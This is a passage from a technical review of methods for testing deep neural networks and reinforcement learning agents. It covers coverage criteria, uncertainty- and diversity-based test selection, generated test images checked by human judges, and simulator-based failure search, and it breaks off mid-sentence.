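*DeepXplore* introduced neuron coverage in 2017, and the survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) lists many successors to it. The survey offers the rationale that activation patterns that are rare on familiar inputs may be the ones linked to errors on unfamiliar inputs.

Much of the evidence in favour of coverage came from adversarial examples, which are images with small changes made to fool the network. Aghababaeyan and colleagues point out that a criterion can be sensitive to such images without helping to find natural images that the network misclassifies. They also found that more varied sets did not generally have higher coverage, since only 13 of the 175 correlations between variety and coverage were positive and significant.

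Newer criteria also have problems. In *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) examine NLC, a 2023 criterion that measures how widely the outputs of a network's units vary and how they vary together. They show that running extra tests can lower the coverage. In their example, a unit outputs +10 and −10 on two tests, giving a variance of 100, and two more tests with outputs of +5 and −5 reduce the variance to 62.5. NLC's designers proposed updating the score only when it rises, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. In experiments, the order changed the score by up to 10.42%.

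Kim and colleagues also object to how NLC's designers evaluated it. The designers assumed that 10,000 ordinary test images are more diverse than 10,000 made by adding random noise to 100 images, and that a good criterion must rank the ordinary set higher. The noisy copies look like duplicates to a person, but the network may process them quite differently. Kim and colleagues argue that diversity depends on whether one compares pixels, meaning or the network's own activations, and that neither diversity nor the ability to reveal faults is the same as coverage. Their point about diversity also applies to geometric diversity, which measures variety in how VGG-16 represents the images, because the network under test may represent them differently.

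Coverage can also guide fuzzing, in which a program repeatedly alters existing inputs and uses the results to decide which to alter next. *FuzzInsight* (Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner, 2026) compared seven coverage criteria and three ways of choosing which images to alter, on four image sets. The alterations included fog, blur and changes in brightness. Retraining on the resulting failures raised accuracy on held-out altered images by an average of 77.5 percentage points and lowered accuracy on the original test images by only 0.4 points.

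The choice of criterion had little effect on these gains but greatly changed the running time. The fastest criterion needed about two hours, while k-multisection neuron coverage needed more than two days. Since such different criteria led to similar gains, the alterations themselves probably account for most of the improvement. The held-out images came from the same fuzzing process, so the gains may not carry over to real fog. The variety of starting images that led to failures depended more on the set-up. An older strategy found failures from only 7% of the available images, while the study's own strategy, which spreads the effort more evenly, found them from 78%.

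Coverage criteria become harder to compute as networks grow. *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026) compares how much computation the criteria need before choosing which to evaluate. One of them, sign-sign coverage, compares pairs of tests and pairs of units, so it takes about sixteen times as long when the numbers of tests and units both double.

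### DeepGD: variety plus uncertainty

*DeepGD* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2024) goes beyond correlations across random sets by using geometric diversity, combined with a measure of the network's uncertainty, to select which images to label. The tester has to run the network on the whole pool to get its confidence scores, but needs no labels until the selection is finished.

DeepGD measures uncertainty with the Gini score, which is 1 minus the sum of the squared confidence scores. An image that the network labels "7" with confidence 0.98 and "1" with confidence 0.02 has a Gini score of about 0.04. An even split between the two labels gives 0.5. The network is more likely to misclassify images with high scores.

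The search looks for a set of fixed size, say 100 images, with a high average Gini score and high geometric diversity. It uses NSGA-II, the genetic algorithm for Pareto search, with each individual in the population being a whole set of images:

1. Start with 700 random sets.
2. To cross two sets, sort each by Gini score and join the most uncertain images of both. The remaining images form a second child.
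3. To mutate a set, take the 2% of its images with the lowest Gini scores. Replace the half of these that add the least diversity with random images from the pool.
4. Keep the better sets and repeat for 300 generations.
5. From the final trade-offs, choose the set closest to an ideal point that combines the highest uncertainty and the highest diversity found.

The authors compared DeepGD with random selection, several white-box methods and three methods based on the network's outputs. DeepGini ranks images by Gini score alone, and MaxP by 1 minus the highest confidence score. ATS looks for uncertain images whose confidence scores differ from those of the images already chosen. The authors reused the image sets, networks and fault clusters from their earlier study. They divided the number of faults found by the largest number that could have been found, which is the number of images selected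 or the total number of faults, whichever is smaller. The table gives averages over the six combinations.

| Method | 100 images | 300 images | 500 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12% | 21% | 31% |
| Neuron coverage (threshold 0.75) | 14% | 24% | 31% |
| Distance-based surprise | 30% | 43% | 56% |
| DeepGini | 42% | 54% | 68% |
| ATS | 43% | 54% | 67% |
| MaxP | 44% | 56% | 70% |
| DeepGD | 47% | 58% | 72% |

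DeepGD's lead over each of the other output-based methods is statistically significant, but most of its advantage over random selection comes from its use of uncertainty. With 100 images, MaxP alone gains 32 percentage points over random selection, and DeepGD adds another three. Aghababaeyan and colleagues recommend DeepGD because the second-best method changes from case to case, so a tester who picks another method might get the worst one. That concern is fair for DeepGini, which found 28% of the possible faults in one digit network where DeepGD found 42%, but it is less convincing for MaxP, which was never more than five points behind DeepGD.

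The shared features could also explain part of DeepGD's lead of two or three points over MaxP. DeepGD spreads its selection through the VGG-16 feature space, which tends to raise the fault count because faults are counted in the same space, while MaxP doesn't use those features.

The fault count is also close to the failure count in small random sets. A random set of 100 Cifar-10 images revealed 14 faults in the 12-layer network, which misclassifies about 17% of images. Most failures in such a set therefore count as separate faults, so a method can raise its fault count considerably just by finding more failures.

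Retraining gives evidence that doesn't depend on the clusters. The authors added 300 selected images to the training data and tested the networks on rotated, sheared, zoomed, blurred and brightened or darkened copies of the test images. DeepGD's selections raised accuracy by 1.3 to 15.8 points, depending on the combination, and beat the best competing method by 0.1 to 2.7 points. On average, they achieved 38% of the improvement available from training on all the altered images, against 32% for ATS and 31% for MaxP. Variety therefore seems to help a little.

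Two features of the experiment limit this result. The retraining comparison leaves out random selection, so it can't show how much better any of the methods is than adding 300 randomly chosen images. Some of the networks were also deliberately undertrained to leave room for improvement. The MNIST networks classified only 84.5% and 88% of the digits correctly, on a task where 99% is easy to reach.

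DeepGD took 200 to 850 seconds per selection, compared with about five for MaxP. This difference is small next to the time people would need to label several hundred images.

### How far a simple score goes

MaxP's strong results agree with an earlier replication, *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization* (Weiss and Tonella, 2022). Weiss and Tonella compared 39 methods on digits, clothes, CIFAR-10 and film reviews, repeating the experiments with 100 separately trained networks. Each method ranked the whole test set, and they measured how early the misclassified inputs appeared. A random order scores about 50% on this measure, and a higher score means that a tester working down the list finds failures sooner.

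On ordinary digits, DeepGini and MaxP (which Weiss and Tonella call Vanilla Softmax) both scored 98.2%. On Cifar-10 they scored 70.9% and 70.8%. Their scores on the film reviews were identical because the two methods always produce the same order when there are only two labels. The neuron-coverage methods that Weiss and Tonella report in detail scored between 39% and 57% on ordinary digits, so some did worse than a random order.

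Weiss and Tonella also explain why earlier results overstated DeepGini's performance. The original study added adversarial examples to the test set. Adversarial attacks usually change an image only until a wrong label scores slightly higher than the right one. The confidence scores are then nearly tied, so the image is easy to detect with an uncertainty score. When Weiss and Tonella instead used images with realistic damage such as noise and blur, DeepGini's score on digits was 88%, compared with over 98% in the original study.

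In the retraining experiments that included random selection, the gains over it were small. DeepGini and MaxP beat random selection by 0.4 to 1.4 points on test sets that included damaged inputs, and by less than 0.3 points on ordinary ones. Some coverage methods did worse than random. The digit networks were better trained than those in the DeepGD study, and the amount of added data differed, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But they suggest that random images would also have produced part of the large retraining gains reported for DeepGD.

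Variety could still help. Weiss and Tonella count every misread input as a separate fault, so a ranking that began with 100 near-copies of one misread digit would be credited with 100 faults. They leave diversity to future work. A reasonable reading of both studies is that a tester should start with MaxP, which takes one line of code, and add a diversity measure if the pool contains many similar images. Aghababaeyan and colleagues suspect that DeepGD is most useful in that situation, but they have not tested this.

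Both approaches tend to miss confident mistakes. If a network labels a cat as a dog with confidence 0.99, an uncertainty score ranks that image near the bottom of the list, and a tester who can label only a few images will never reach it. Random selection gives it the same chance of being labelled as any other image.

### From the pool to use

A fixed labelled pool works well for comparing methods, because every method uses the same images and all the failures in the pool are known. But a percentage such as "72% of faults" covers only the faults that appear in that pool. If a network fails on house numbers photographed at night and the pool contains no such images, missing that fault doesn't lower any method's percentage.

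The results also depend on which images researchers put in the pool. Weiss and Tonella's clothing networks misclassified about 10% of ordinary test images, but 28% of a test set that also included damaged ones. Neither figure is the failure rate of a clothing classifier in a shop, which would depend on how often its camera produces blurred or badly lit images.

Selecting test images makes the failure rate even less representative of use. DeepGD's sets of 100 Cifar-10 images revealed an average of 59 faults in the 12-layer network, so the network misclassified at least 59 images per set on average, compared with 17% of the full test set. As with the searches on the parking agent, the higher rate mostly reflects how well the method finds failures. Estimating the network's failure rate on the pool requires a random sample, or a correction for how the tester chose the images.

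Weiss and Tonella recommend that a company with a classifier already in service use its recorded inputs as the pool, which can bring the tests closer to real conditions. They note that even then, a wrong label does not always make the whole product fail, because other parts of the system may compensate for it.

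## Generated images judged by people

Generating new images can expose failures that no image in an existing pool would trigger. Most generators give a changed image the same label as the original, called the seed. If that label is wrong, the reported failure may be a mistake in the test rather than in the network.

### Ways to change a handwritten 5

The simplest generators change the pixels of an existing image. DeepXplore brightens or darkens the image or covers part of it, and DLFuzz adds faint noise. Neither tool can turn a 5 in one person's handwriting into a 5 in another person's. Both are white-box tools, because they use the network's activations to raise neuron coverage, but a black-box search could make the same changes.

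Other generators change the digit's shape. The program Potrace traces the digit and describes it as a chain of Bézier curves. Each curve has a start point, an end point and two control points that bend the line between them. The generator moves one of these points slightly, and a graphics library redraws the digit at 28 by 28 pixels. This keeps the strokes smooth and the background black. Riccio and Tonella did not find an effective description of this kind for complex photographs.

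A generative network can learn from example images how to produce similar ones. In a variational autoencoder (VAE), an encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, its latent code, and a decoder reconstructs the image from the code. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), one network generates images from random codes while another learns to distinguish them from real images, and the first is trained to make the second mistake its images for real ones. After training, a small change to a code usually produces a small, plausible change in the image. A tester can therefore search the space of codes, called the latent space, instead of the pixels. A tool called Sinvad adds a random number to one entry of the code. Another, Feature Perturbations, alters the output of the generator's early layers, which control the image's larger features. Both can work as black-box tools, using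 the classifier's confidence scores to judge whether a change has brought the image closer to being misclassified.

### DeepJanus: pairs on either side of the boundary

Riccio and Tonella (2020) introduced DeepJanus in *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing*. It searches for pairs of similar digits where the classifier gets one right and the other wrong. These pairs map the boundary of the region where the classifier works. DeepJanus needs the digits described as curves, and it needs the classifier's confidence scores.

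The search starts by copying a correctly read seed twice and moving a point in one of the copies. It then computes a margin for each image x:

eval(x) = confidence in the correct label − highest confidence in any other label

The margin is positive if the classifier is right and negative if it is wrong. For a pair of images a and b, the search has two goals:

- Minimise eval(a) × eval(b), using −1 in place of any product that is not positive.
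- Maximise s − k·d(a, b). Here s is the distance to the nearest pair in the archive, d is the pixel-by-pixel distance between the two images, and k is a weight (0.1 for digits).

Suppose the classifier gives the first image of a 5 a confidence of 0.90 for "5" and 0.06 for "6", a margin of 0.84. The second image gets 0.55 and 0.40, a margin of 0.15, so the product of the margins is 0.126. Another mutation changes the second image's scores to 0.44 and 0.51. Its margin is then −0.07, so the product is negative and the pair lies across the boundary. The first goal can't improve further, so the search now makes the two images more similar and moves the pair away from those in the archive. If a new pair is too close to an archived one, DeepJanus keeps only the pair whose two images are more alike.

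To check the results, Riccio and Tonella trained two classifiers of the same design, a strong one (99.1% accuracy) and a weak one (84.3%). For each classifier, they picked 90 images it had misread, nine per digit. They recruited 20 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, to name the digit in each image and rate their confidence from −2 to 2. The judges recognised the intended digit in 82 of the weak classifier's images and 69 of the strong one's. Their average confidence in these correct answers was 1.52 for the weak classifier and 0.46 for the strong one.

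A strong classifier correctly classifies nearly every clear digit, so the search has to distort digits more to make it fail, and people may struggle to read those digits too. Reported failures therefore tend to become less trustworthy as the system improves. Still, the 69 recognisable digits are reasonable evidence that the strong classifier makes real mistakes, although only one person judged each image.

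Riccio and Tonella used American road-design guidelines instead of human judges for a simulated car driven by a neural network. The guidelines require bends to have a radius of at least 47 feet at the car's speed of 15 mph. A network trained on varied roads left its lane on 142 of the roads DeepJanus generated, but only one of those roads met the guideline, and by less than five inches. A network trained on a single winding road failed on 229 roads, 56 of which met the guideline. This check is easy to repeat because the standard is written down, but there is no equivalent standard for handwriting.

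### DeepHyperion: a map of features

A developer can't tell from a list of failing pairs which kinds of digit cause failures. *DeepHyperion* (Zohdinasab, Gambi and colleagues, 2021) addressed this with MAP-Elites, which keeps the best test for each combination of chosen features. The tool needs the same access as DeepJanus.

Three of the researchers chose the features by describing 630 real digits and rating each on a five-point scale. They then looked for measurements that matched their ratings. Boldness correlated with the number of light pixels (0.67), discontinuity with the length of the jumps between separate parts of the digit (0.90), and slant with the slope of a line fitted through the digit (0.43). They dropped smoothness because they often disagreed about it and their best measurement of it had a correlation of only 0.05.

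Like DeepJanus, DeepHyperion changes digits by moving points in their curves. It keeps the digit with the lowest margin in each cell of the map. In one-hour runs starting from images of the digit 5, it found failures in more than 100 cells for every pair of features, on maps with up to 25 cells per side. On the map of slant and boldness, it found failures in at least 250 more cells than either DeepJanus or DLFuzz. It produced 7,292 failures in total, compared with 43 for DeepJanus and 111 for DLFuzz, but these totals exaggerate the difference because DeepJanus discards near-copies by design.

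On the resulting maps, thin digits that leaned to the left or had gaps were very likely to fail. Bold 5s also caused failures when part of the figure closed into a circle, and Zohdinasab and colleagues remark that these can look like a 6 or a 9. If a person would also read such a digit as a 6, the classifier has made no mistake. The study did not ask people to check the generated digits, so it is unclear how many of the 7,292 failures are of this kind.

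The failure probabilities on the maps may also be higher than they would be for real digits. DeepHyperion marks a cell as failure-prone if the search put enough digits there for a reliable estimate and more than 80% of them failed. The search made those digits by altering others that were already failing or close to it, so a real 5 with the same slant and thickness may be much easier to read.

### Five generators and 220 judges

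In their 2022 study, Riccio and Tonella compared five generators using 220 judges, again from Mechanical Turk. Each generator produced 100 images from handwritten 5s and 100 from 5s in house numbers. All except DeepJanus also produced 20 from photographs of pizza in ImageNet, a large image collection with 1,000 labels. The classifier under test had misclassified all the generated images.

Two people judged each image. For the digits, they picked a number from 0 to 9 or said that the image showed no digit. For the photographs, they chose one of four options: "pizza", the classifier's answer, some other object, or no object. Riccio and Tonella counted an image as valid if both people gave it a label from the task, and left out images where the two disagreed about validity. In the table, the first figure is the share of images that were valid, and the second is the share of valid images that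 kept their original label.

| Generator | What it changes | Handwritten digits | House numbers | Pizza |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | Pixels | 81% / 92% | 77% / 79% | 90% / 94% |
| DLFuzz | Pixels | 100% / 99% | 96% / 50% | 100% / 95% |
| Sinvad | Latent code | 100% / 58% | 90% / 9% | 60% / 83% |
| Feature Perturbations | Generator's early layers | 99% / 54% | 81% / 46% | 100% / 100% |
| DeepJanus | Curves | 100% / 93% | 61% / 9% | not tested |

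People could read most of the generated images as digits, but many no longer looked like a 5. In the most extreme case, Sinvad's house numbers, 90% of the images looked like digits, but only 9% of those still looked like a 5. The judges read one of them as a 1. If the classifier also labels that image 1, it is correct, and the tool reports a failure only because the expected label is still 5. Multiplying the two percentages suggests that about 8% of Sinvad's house-number failures were real, so counting all of them would overestimate the number of real failures about twelvefold.

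An unreadable image has no correct label, so the classifier's output for it can't be a misclassification. A product might reasonably be required to reject unreadable images, but then the oracle should check whether the product rejects them, not whether it labels them "5".

The causes of invalid images differ between tools. DeepXplore's lighting change turned some digits almost completely white or black. Sinvad lets the generator's internal values go outside the range they had in training, which Feature Perturbations prevents. DeepJanus did well on handwritten digits, but its curve description reduced house numbers to black-and-white outlines. Its 93% for handwritten digits isn't directly comparable with the 77% (69 of 90) for the strong classifier in the 2020 study, because the later study tested a different network, used only 5s and left out images that divided the judges.

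Leaving out disputed images probably makes the generators' results look better, since those images are likely to be the most ambiguous. The judges disagreed about roughly a quarter to a third of each tool's house-number images and half of Sinvad's pizza images, so Sinvad's 60% figure for pizzas is based on only ten images.

### Can software do the judging?

Human judges cost money and take time, so Riccio and Tonella also tried two automatic validators, SelfOracle and DAIV. Both need the classifier's training images but not access to the classifier itself. Each uses a variational autoencoder (VAE) trained on those images. The VAE reconstructs familiar images accurately and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large error suggests that an image doesn't belong to the task. SelfOracle fits a probability distribution to the errors on the training images and sets a threshold that only a chosen share of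 them, here 0.01%, should exceed. DAIV also needs images that clearly don't belong, such as clothes for a digit classifier, and picks the threshold that best separates them from the training images.

The validators accepted 84% of the generated images and agreed with the judges 78% of the time on average. Riccio and Tonella describe this as a good match, which seems generous. The judges considered most of the images valid, so a validator that accepted every image would have agreed with them about 88% of the time, based on the reported counts.

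For handwritten digits, both validators, DAIV and SelfOracle, accepted all 19 images that the judges rejected. DAIV also rejected 138 digits that the judges considered valid, and SelfOracle rejected 60. Many of these had a slightly grey background, which people ignore but the training images never have. The validators accepted every pizza photograph, including some that people saw as a meaningless patchwork. The VAE had learned so many textures from ImageNet that it could reconstruct almost any image.

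A validator of this kind measures how closely an image resembles the training data, which is only loosely related to whether a person can read it. It also doesn't check the label. Both validators accepted all of Sinvad's house numbers, although few still showed a 5. Riccio and Tonella recommend adding label checks to the generators and training the validators on slightly noisy images.

### Newer generators

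Better generative networks may produce more usable tests. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and Stocco, 2024) compared VAEs, GANs and diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image in many small steps. The study covered five classification tasks and used 364 human evaluations to help judge the results, including whether images were valid and kept their labels. On ImageNet, diffusion models produced more valid images that the classifier got wrong. Because the generative network is separate from the classifier, a tester needs either a ready-made network or suitable images to train one. More advanced designs take more resources to train.

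Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing*, presented Mimicry, a black-box tool that uses the classifier's confidence scores to move an image towards the boundary with a particular other label. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, used Mimicry to study truncation, which pulls a latent code w towards the average code w̄:

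w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄)

Setting ψ = 1 leaves the code unchanged, and smaller values make the image more typical. The tool then mixes in some of a rival label's code and searches for the smallest amount that changes the classifier's prediction. It needs the classifier's confidence scores and a generator that can produce images of any chosen class.

Merabishvili and colleagues first screened the images automatically, using the classifier's confidence and the similarity between the images before and after mixing. Two people then decided whether each remaining image was a valid example of its original class. For handwritten digits, they accepted 11 of 25 images without truncation and 20 of 25 with truncation at ψ = 0.6. For small colour photographs, the number rose from 13 to 17. Truncation also reduced the variety of the images, by about a fifth for the digits on a standard measure of visual difference.

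Each setting had only 25 images, so the smaller gain could be chance, though the larger one is fairly convincing. The two judges knew which class each image was supposed to show, and this may have made them more willing to accept it. Riccio and Tonella used a stricter check, in which judges had to name the digit themselves.

Duan, Dwyer and Yang (2026), in *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks*, did not use human judges to check their tool, LATTE. LATTE encodes a seed and an image from another class, moves the seed's code 30% of the way towards the other image's code, and decodes the result. The tester needs a trained VAE-type network and labelled images, but needs only predicted labels from the classifier. LATTE found more failures than Sinvad or Mimicry on all six networks in the comparison.

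Duan and colleagues count a failure whenever the classifier's answer differs from its answer for the seed, and they acknowledge that this is not necessarily an error. To check that images stayed close to their seeds, they measured the distance between the two using DINOv2, a network that turns images into numerical descriptions. On handwritten digits, the average distance was 0.11 for LATTE, 0.13 for Sinvad and 0.16 for Mimicry. This is encouraging, but a stroke that closes a small gap can turn a 5 into a 6 while changing little else. When LATTE moved halfway to the other image, it found more failures, but the distance rose to about 0.29 on one of the digit networks. Some of the extra failures may therefore be images that now show a different digit, and only human judges could establish how many.

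Testers who change pixels also use automatic similarity scores in place of human judges. Duan, Che and Yang (2026) used such scores in *Testing Neural Networks via Bayesian-Guided Exploration of Decision Landscapes* for BayesWarp, a white-box tool that alters the parts of an image that most affect the classifier's decision.

### Readable images that never occur

Even a perfect human check shows only that a person can read an image the classifier misreads, not that the image would occur in use. The judges recognised digits in 61% of the house numbers from DeepJanus, but an ordinary colour camera would not produce those black-and-white outlines. A generative network produces more natural images, but they resemble its training data, which may differ from the images the classifier receives in use.

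None of these studies measured how often images like the ones they generated turn up in use. A feature map like DeepHyperion's could help developers estimate this, because they can measure the slant and boldness of recorded digits and sort them into the same cells. A weakness on thin, left-leaning 5s would be urgent if they made up one in 50 of the digits that a post office scans, but would hardly matter if they made up one in a million, even if the classifier misread every one.

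## Simulator experiments on reinforcement learning agents

A failing test is easier to trust for an agent than for an image classifier, because developers can write down which configurations are allowed and the simulator shows whether the agent crashed. The main obstacle is that simulator runs take a long time, so testers need a way to choose which ones to make. Researchers have based this choice on recorded episodes, dead ends in a game, the log of the agent's training, and ordinary knowledge of what makes a task hard.

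### Recombining recorded episodes

STARLA, a tool by Zolfagharian and colleagues, is a genetic algorithm that evolves whole episodes, each a sequence of states and actions. It starts from 1,500 random episodes. To cross two episodes, it picks a random point in one, looks for another that passes through a matching state, and swaps the parts that follow.

Two states match if the agent rates every action about equally in both. STARLA divides the agent's Q-value for each action a by a bucket width d, rounds up, and compares the results:

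⌈Q(s₁, a)/d⌉ = ⌈Q(s₂, a)/d⌉ for every a

With d = 1, Q-values of 7.2 and 7.9 fall into the same bucket, while 7.9 and 8.1 do not. States whose Q-values share a bucket for every action form one abstract state. In Cart Pole, a pole-balancing task, this grouping reduced about 250,000 recorded states to 1,035 abstract ones.

The search tries to lower three scores:

- the episode's total reward
- 1 minus the probability of failure, which a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) predicts from the abstract states in the episode
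- the agent's certainty, measured as the average gap between the probability of the action it chose and that of the next most likely action.

The third score helps because a small disturbance can easily change an uncertain agent's action. Mutation creates this disturbance by slightly changing one state, such as the pole's angle, and running the simulator from there. Crossover uses no simulator time during the search, because STARLA runs the spliced episodes only at the end.

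In that final run the agent may depart from the spliced episode. STARLA then feeds it the recorded state instead of the one the simulator produced, and discards the episode if the agent still chooses a different action. Zolfagharian and colleagues defend the substitution by noting that real sensors are imprecise and the two states are usually similar. In Cart Pole, the cosine distance between the two states was below 0.25 in 94% of these cases. That threshold is loose, because state vectors at that distance are about 41 degrees apart and cosine distance ignores their magnitude. Some of the failures may therefore depend on sensor errors larger than any the agent would meet.

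The experiments used Cart Pole and Mountain Car. In Cart Pole, running off the track counted as a failure, but dropping the pole did not. In Mountain Car, a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, and it failed if it crossed the left edge. Random testing received the same number of runs as STARLA, with the 1,500 starting episodes either counted toward that number or left out.

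| Task and budget | Runs | Failures, STARLA | Failures, random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole, starting episodes free | 5,441 | 2,367 | 1,789 |
| Cart Pole, starting episodes included | 6,941 | 2,861 | 2,291 |
| Mountain Car, starting episodes free | 2,948 | 466 | 390 |
| Mountain Car, starting episodes included | 4,448 | 657 | 591 |

STARLA found 11% to 32% more failures than random testing, but it also used training episodes and Q-values, which random testing does not need. Both agents failed easily, with a third of the random Cart Pole episodes ending in failure. Zolfagharian and colleagues explain that the standard rewards do little to discourage these failures, and they expect far fewer in real agents. The experiment therefore does not show how STARLA would perform when failures are rare, which is when a tester most needs a search.

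The random forest classified episodes with a precision and recall of 97% in Cart Pole and 99% in Mountain Car. This task is easy because the input is the complete episode, including the moments just before the failure. Zolfagharian and colleagues also trained decision trees to produce readable rules. One rule describes a cart near the right-hand border with the pole leaning so far to the right that the agent can save it only by driving off the track. A developer could learn more from this rule than from many separate failures. The trees' accuracy was also well above 90%, but it is harder to interpret because the failing episodes in their training data came from STARLA and the passing ones from random runs. The trees may partly have learned to tell spliced episodes from ordinary ones.

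### Starting next to a dead end

Tappler, Cano and colleagues (2022), in *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, tested agents that play Super Mario Bros. Their method needs neither logs nor Q-values. It first uses a depth-first search, without the agent, to find a route to the goal. The search tries an action, continues from the resulting state, and backtracks whenever Mario dies. If every continuation from a state fails, it backtracks further.

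Tappler and colleagues call some states on this route boundary states. The player can still win from a boundary state, but one wrong move leads to a state from which the search found no way forward, and the game is lost. For the parking agent, a boundary state would be a moment when the agent can still avoid hitting the car next to it by steering away at once.

When the game behaves randomly, the search has to repeat each action to see all its outcomes. If the rarest outcome has probability p, it takes log(1 − c)/log(1 − p) repetitions to see that outcome at least once with probability c. For p = 0.1 and c = 0.9, that is 22 repetitions, rounded up.

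To run a test, the method replays the route up to a boundary state, hands control to the agent, and checks whether Mario dies within 40 steps. The route includes a way out of that state, so the agent cannot fail merely because the situation was impossible. Further tests start a few steps before or after the boundary, or try every combination of actions just ahead of it.

After 80,000 training episodes, the agent that could only run and jump to the right died in 10% of the basic boundary tests, while the agent with the most available moves died in about 38%. Tests that started slightly off the boundary exposed weaknesses where the basic tests had found none. The search took a few minutes on a laptop, while training the agents took several days on a cluster.

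These percentages apply only when the agent is already in danger. An agent that jumps early may never stand at the edge of the pit, where the test puts it, so its failure rate in ordinary play could be far lower. The comparison may also favour the agent with two moves, because the search built its route from those same two moves, and the other agents may have started in positions they seldom reach in their own play.

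### Learning from the training log

Biagiola and Tonella's tool, INDAGO, uses a small neural network as the surrogate and trains it on the agent's training log to predict the probability of failure. An agent acts almost at random early in training and fails everywhere, so Biagiola and Tonella drop the first part of the log. For parking, they dropped the first half.

The surrogate is poor at predicting whether an individual configuration will fail. On parking data held out from its training, only 24% of the configurations it flagged had failed, and it flagged 17% of the failures. It is still useful for search, because a search needs only a rough indication of which direction to move in, and the simulator checks the final candidates.

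INDAGO's hill climber typically starts from a logged failure. At each step it computes the saliency of every input, which is the slope of the predicted failure probability as that input changes, and adjusts the input with the steepest slope. For example, if the car's heading has the steepest slope and it is positive, the search increases the heading. INDAGO also has a genetic algorithm that can use saliency.

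Besides the parking agent, Biagiola and Tonella tested two others that later studies have reused:

- The humanoid agent controls a two-legged robot that has to stay upright for 300 steps. A configuration sets 47 starting positions and velocities, each within 0.03 of a standard pose.
- The driving agent steers a car from camera images. A configuration lists 12 pieces of track, and the agent fails if it leaves the road.

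Biagiola and Tonella had each method propose 100 configurations, and repeated this ten times. Because the humanoid and driving simulators are nondeterministic, they ran every configuration in them ten times and counted it as a failure if the agent failed in more than half of the runs. The sampling method in the table, from Uesato and colleagues, generates many random configurations and uses the surrogate to pick the one with the highest predicted chance of failure. INDAGO's two searches started from logged failures and used saliency.

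| Method | Parking failures | Humanoid failures | Driving failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sampling | 13 | 1 | 5 |
| INDAGO, hill climbing | 13 | 3 | 11 |
| INDAGO, genetic algorithm | 27 | 4 | 42 |

The genetic algorithm found the most failures, but many of them were alike. To measure this, Biagiola and Tonella recorded how the agent moved in each failing run, grouped similar movements into k clusters, and calculated how evenly a method's failures were spread over them. Their measure is the normalised entropy

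H = −(Σ ηᵢ log₂ ηᵢ) / log₂ k

where ηᵢ is the share of the failures in cluster i. Ten failures split evenly between two clusters give H = 1, and a split of nine to one gives 0.47. In driving, the genetic algorithm scored 0.13 and the hill climber 0.87. Most of the 42 driving failures were therefore much the same accident, and Biagiola and Tonella recommend the hill climber unless only the number of failures matters.

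In a second experiment, the agents trained on easier configurations, which left only 17 usable failures in the parking log and 13 in the driving log, too few for the surrogate to learn much from. Biagiola and Tonella replaced it with a surrogate that predicts how close the agent comes to failing. They measured this in parking by the length of the episode, since a long episode suggests that the agent struggled, and in driving by the car's largest distance from the middle of the road. Hill climbing from random starts then found 3 parking, 12 humanoid and 10 driving failures, compared with 3 of each using the original kind of surrogate and at most 1 of each using random testing. Near misses can apparently make up for a lack of failures in the log, at least where the tester can measure them well.

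Biagiola and Tonella also checked whether the failing configurations were solvable by resuming each agent's training on them. Every agent learned to handle them, so the failures reflect weaknesses of the agents. Biagiola and Tonella add that such failures could realistically occur in production, but this does not follow, because a solvable layout may never occur in a real car park.

### Variety as a second goal

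*The Pursuit of Diversity* (Bartlett, Liem and Panichella, 2025) extends INDAGO with a second objective, distance from the tests already in the archive. The extended tool, INDAGO-Nexus, uses Pareto search to find configurations that are far from those tests and to which the surrogate model gives a high probability of failure. When the Pareto front stops improving, the tool moves one configuration from the front to the archive and restarts the search. It can choose either the configuration with the highest predicted failure probability or the one at the "knee" of the front, where a small gain in one objective starts to require a large loss in the other.

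Bartlett and colleagues counted unique failures (clusters of similar failing behaviour) over 50 runs of each tool. In driving, INDAGO-Nexus found a median of 5.5 against INDAGO's 3, or 83% more. In parking, it found 7 against 5, or 40% more, although it found fewer failures in total (10 against 14.5). On the humanoid, both tools found one unique failure.

The comparison probably overstates the new tool's advantage. Bartlett and colleagues ran INDAGO with its genetic algorithm because that setting finds the most failures, but Biagiola and Tonella had already shown that its failures are less varied than the hill climber's. Part of the 83% advantage might disappear if the new tool were compared with the hill climber. The knee also mattered less than Bartlett and colleagues suggest. In parking, it raised the median from 3 or 4 unique failures to about 7, but in driving, the configurations with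 the highest predicted failure probability did slightly better than those at the knee, with a median of 6 against 5 or 5.5.

INDAGO-Nexus also found its first failure sooner than INDAGO, by 18% in parking and 67% in driving. INDAGO's times hardly varied across the 50 runs, which suggests that they were mainly set by a fixed time limit on its search. If so, a tester could save some of the same time by lowering the limit.

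Xu and colleagues mention a later version of INDAGO-Nexus that compared five types of surrogate on the same three agents. The best type differed from agent to agent.

### Predicting the whole episode

INDAGO's surrogate goes straight from the configuration to a prediction of pass or fail, although the training log also records what happened at every step in between. DreamTest, the tool of Xu and colleagues, uses these steps to train a world model, a network that predicts how a situation will develop. It can then play out a new configuration without the simulator or the agent:

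1. A network turns the configuration into a numerical summary of the starting situation. The model adds a random component, so that one configuration can lead to several different episodes.
2. The model predicts the agent's next action from the summary.
3. It updates the summary using the action and the configuration. The configuration enters at every step so that, for example, the shape of a distant bend is still available when the car gets there.
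4. From the new summary, it predicts what the agent would observe, its reward, the probability that the episode ends here, and the probability that such an ending would be a failure.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the episode has almost certainly ended or reaches a time limit.

The model trains on logged episodes by comparing its predictions with the record. An extra penalty trains it to keep predicting without the logged observations, which it won't have for a new configuration. It learns to predict failure only from the last step of each episode, because the outcome isn't settled before then.

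The failure score combines the two probabilities from step 4. Let dₜ be the predicted probability that an episode still running at step t ends there, and yₜ the predicted probability that it ends in failure. The score of one predicted episode is

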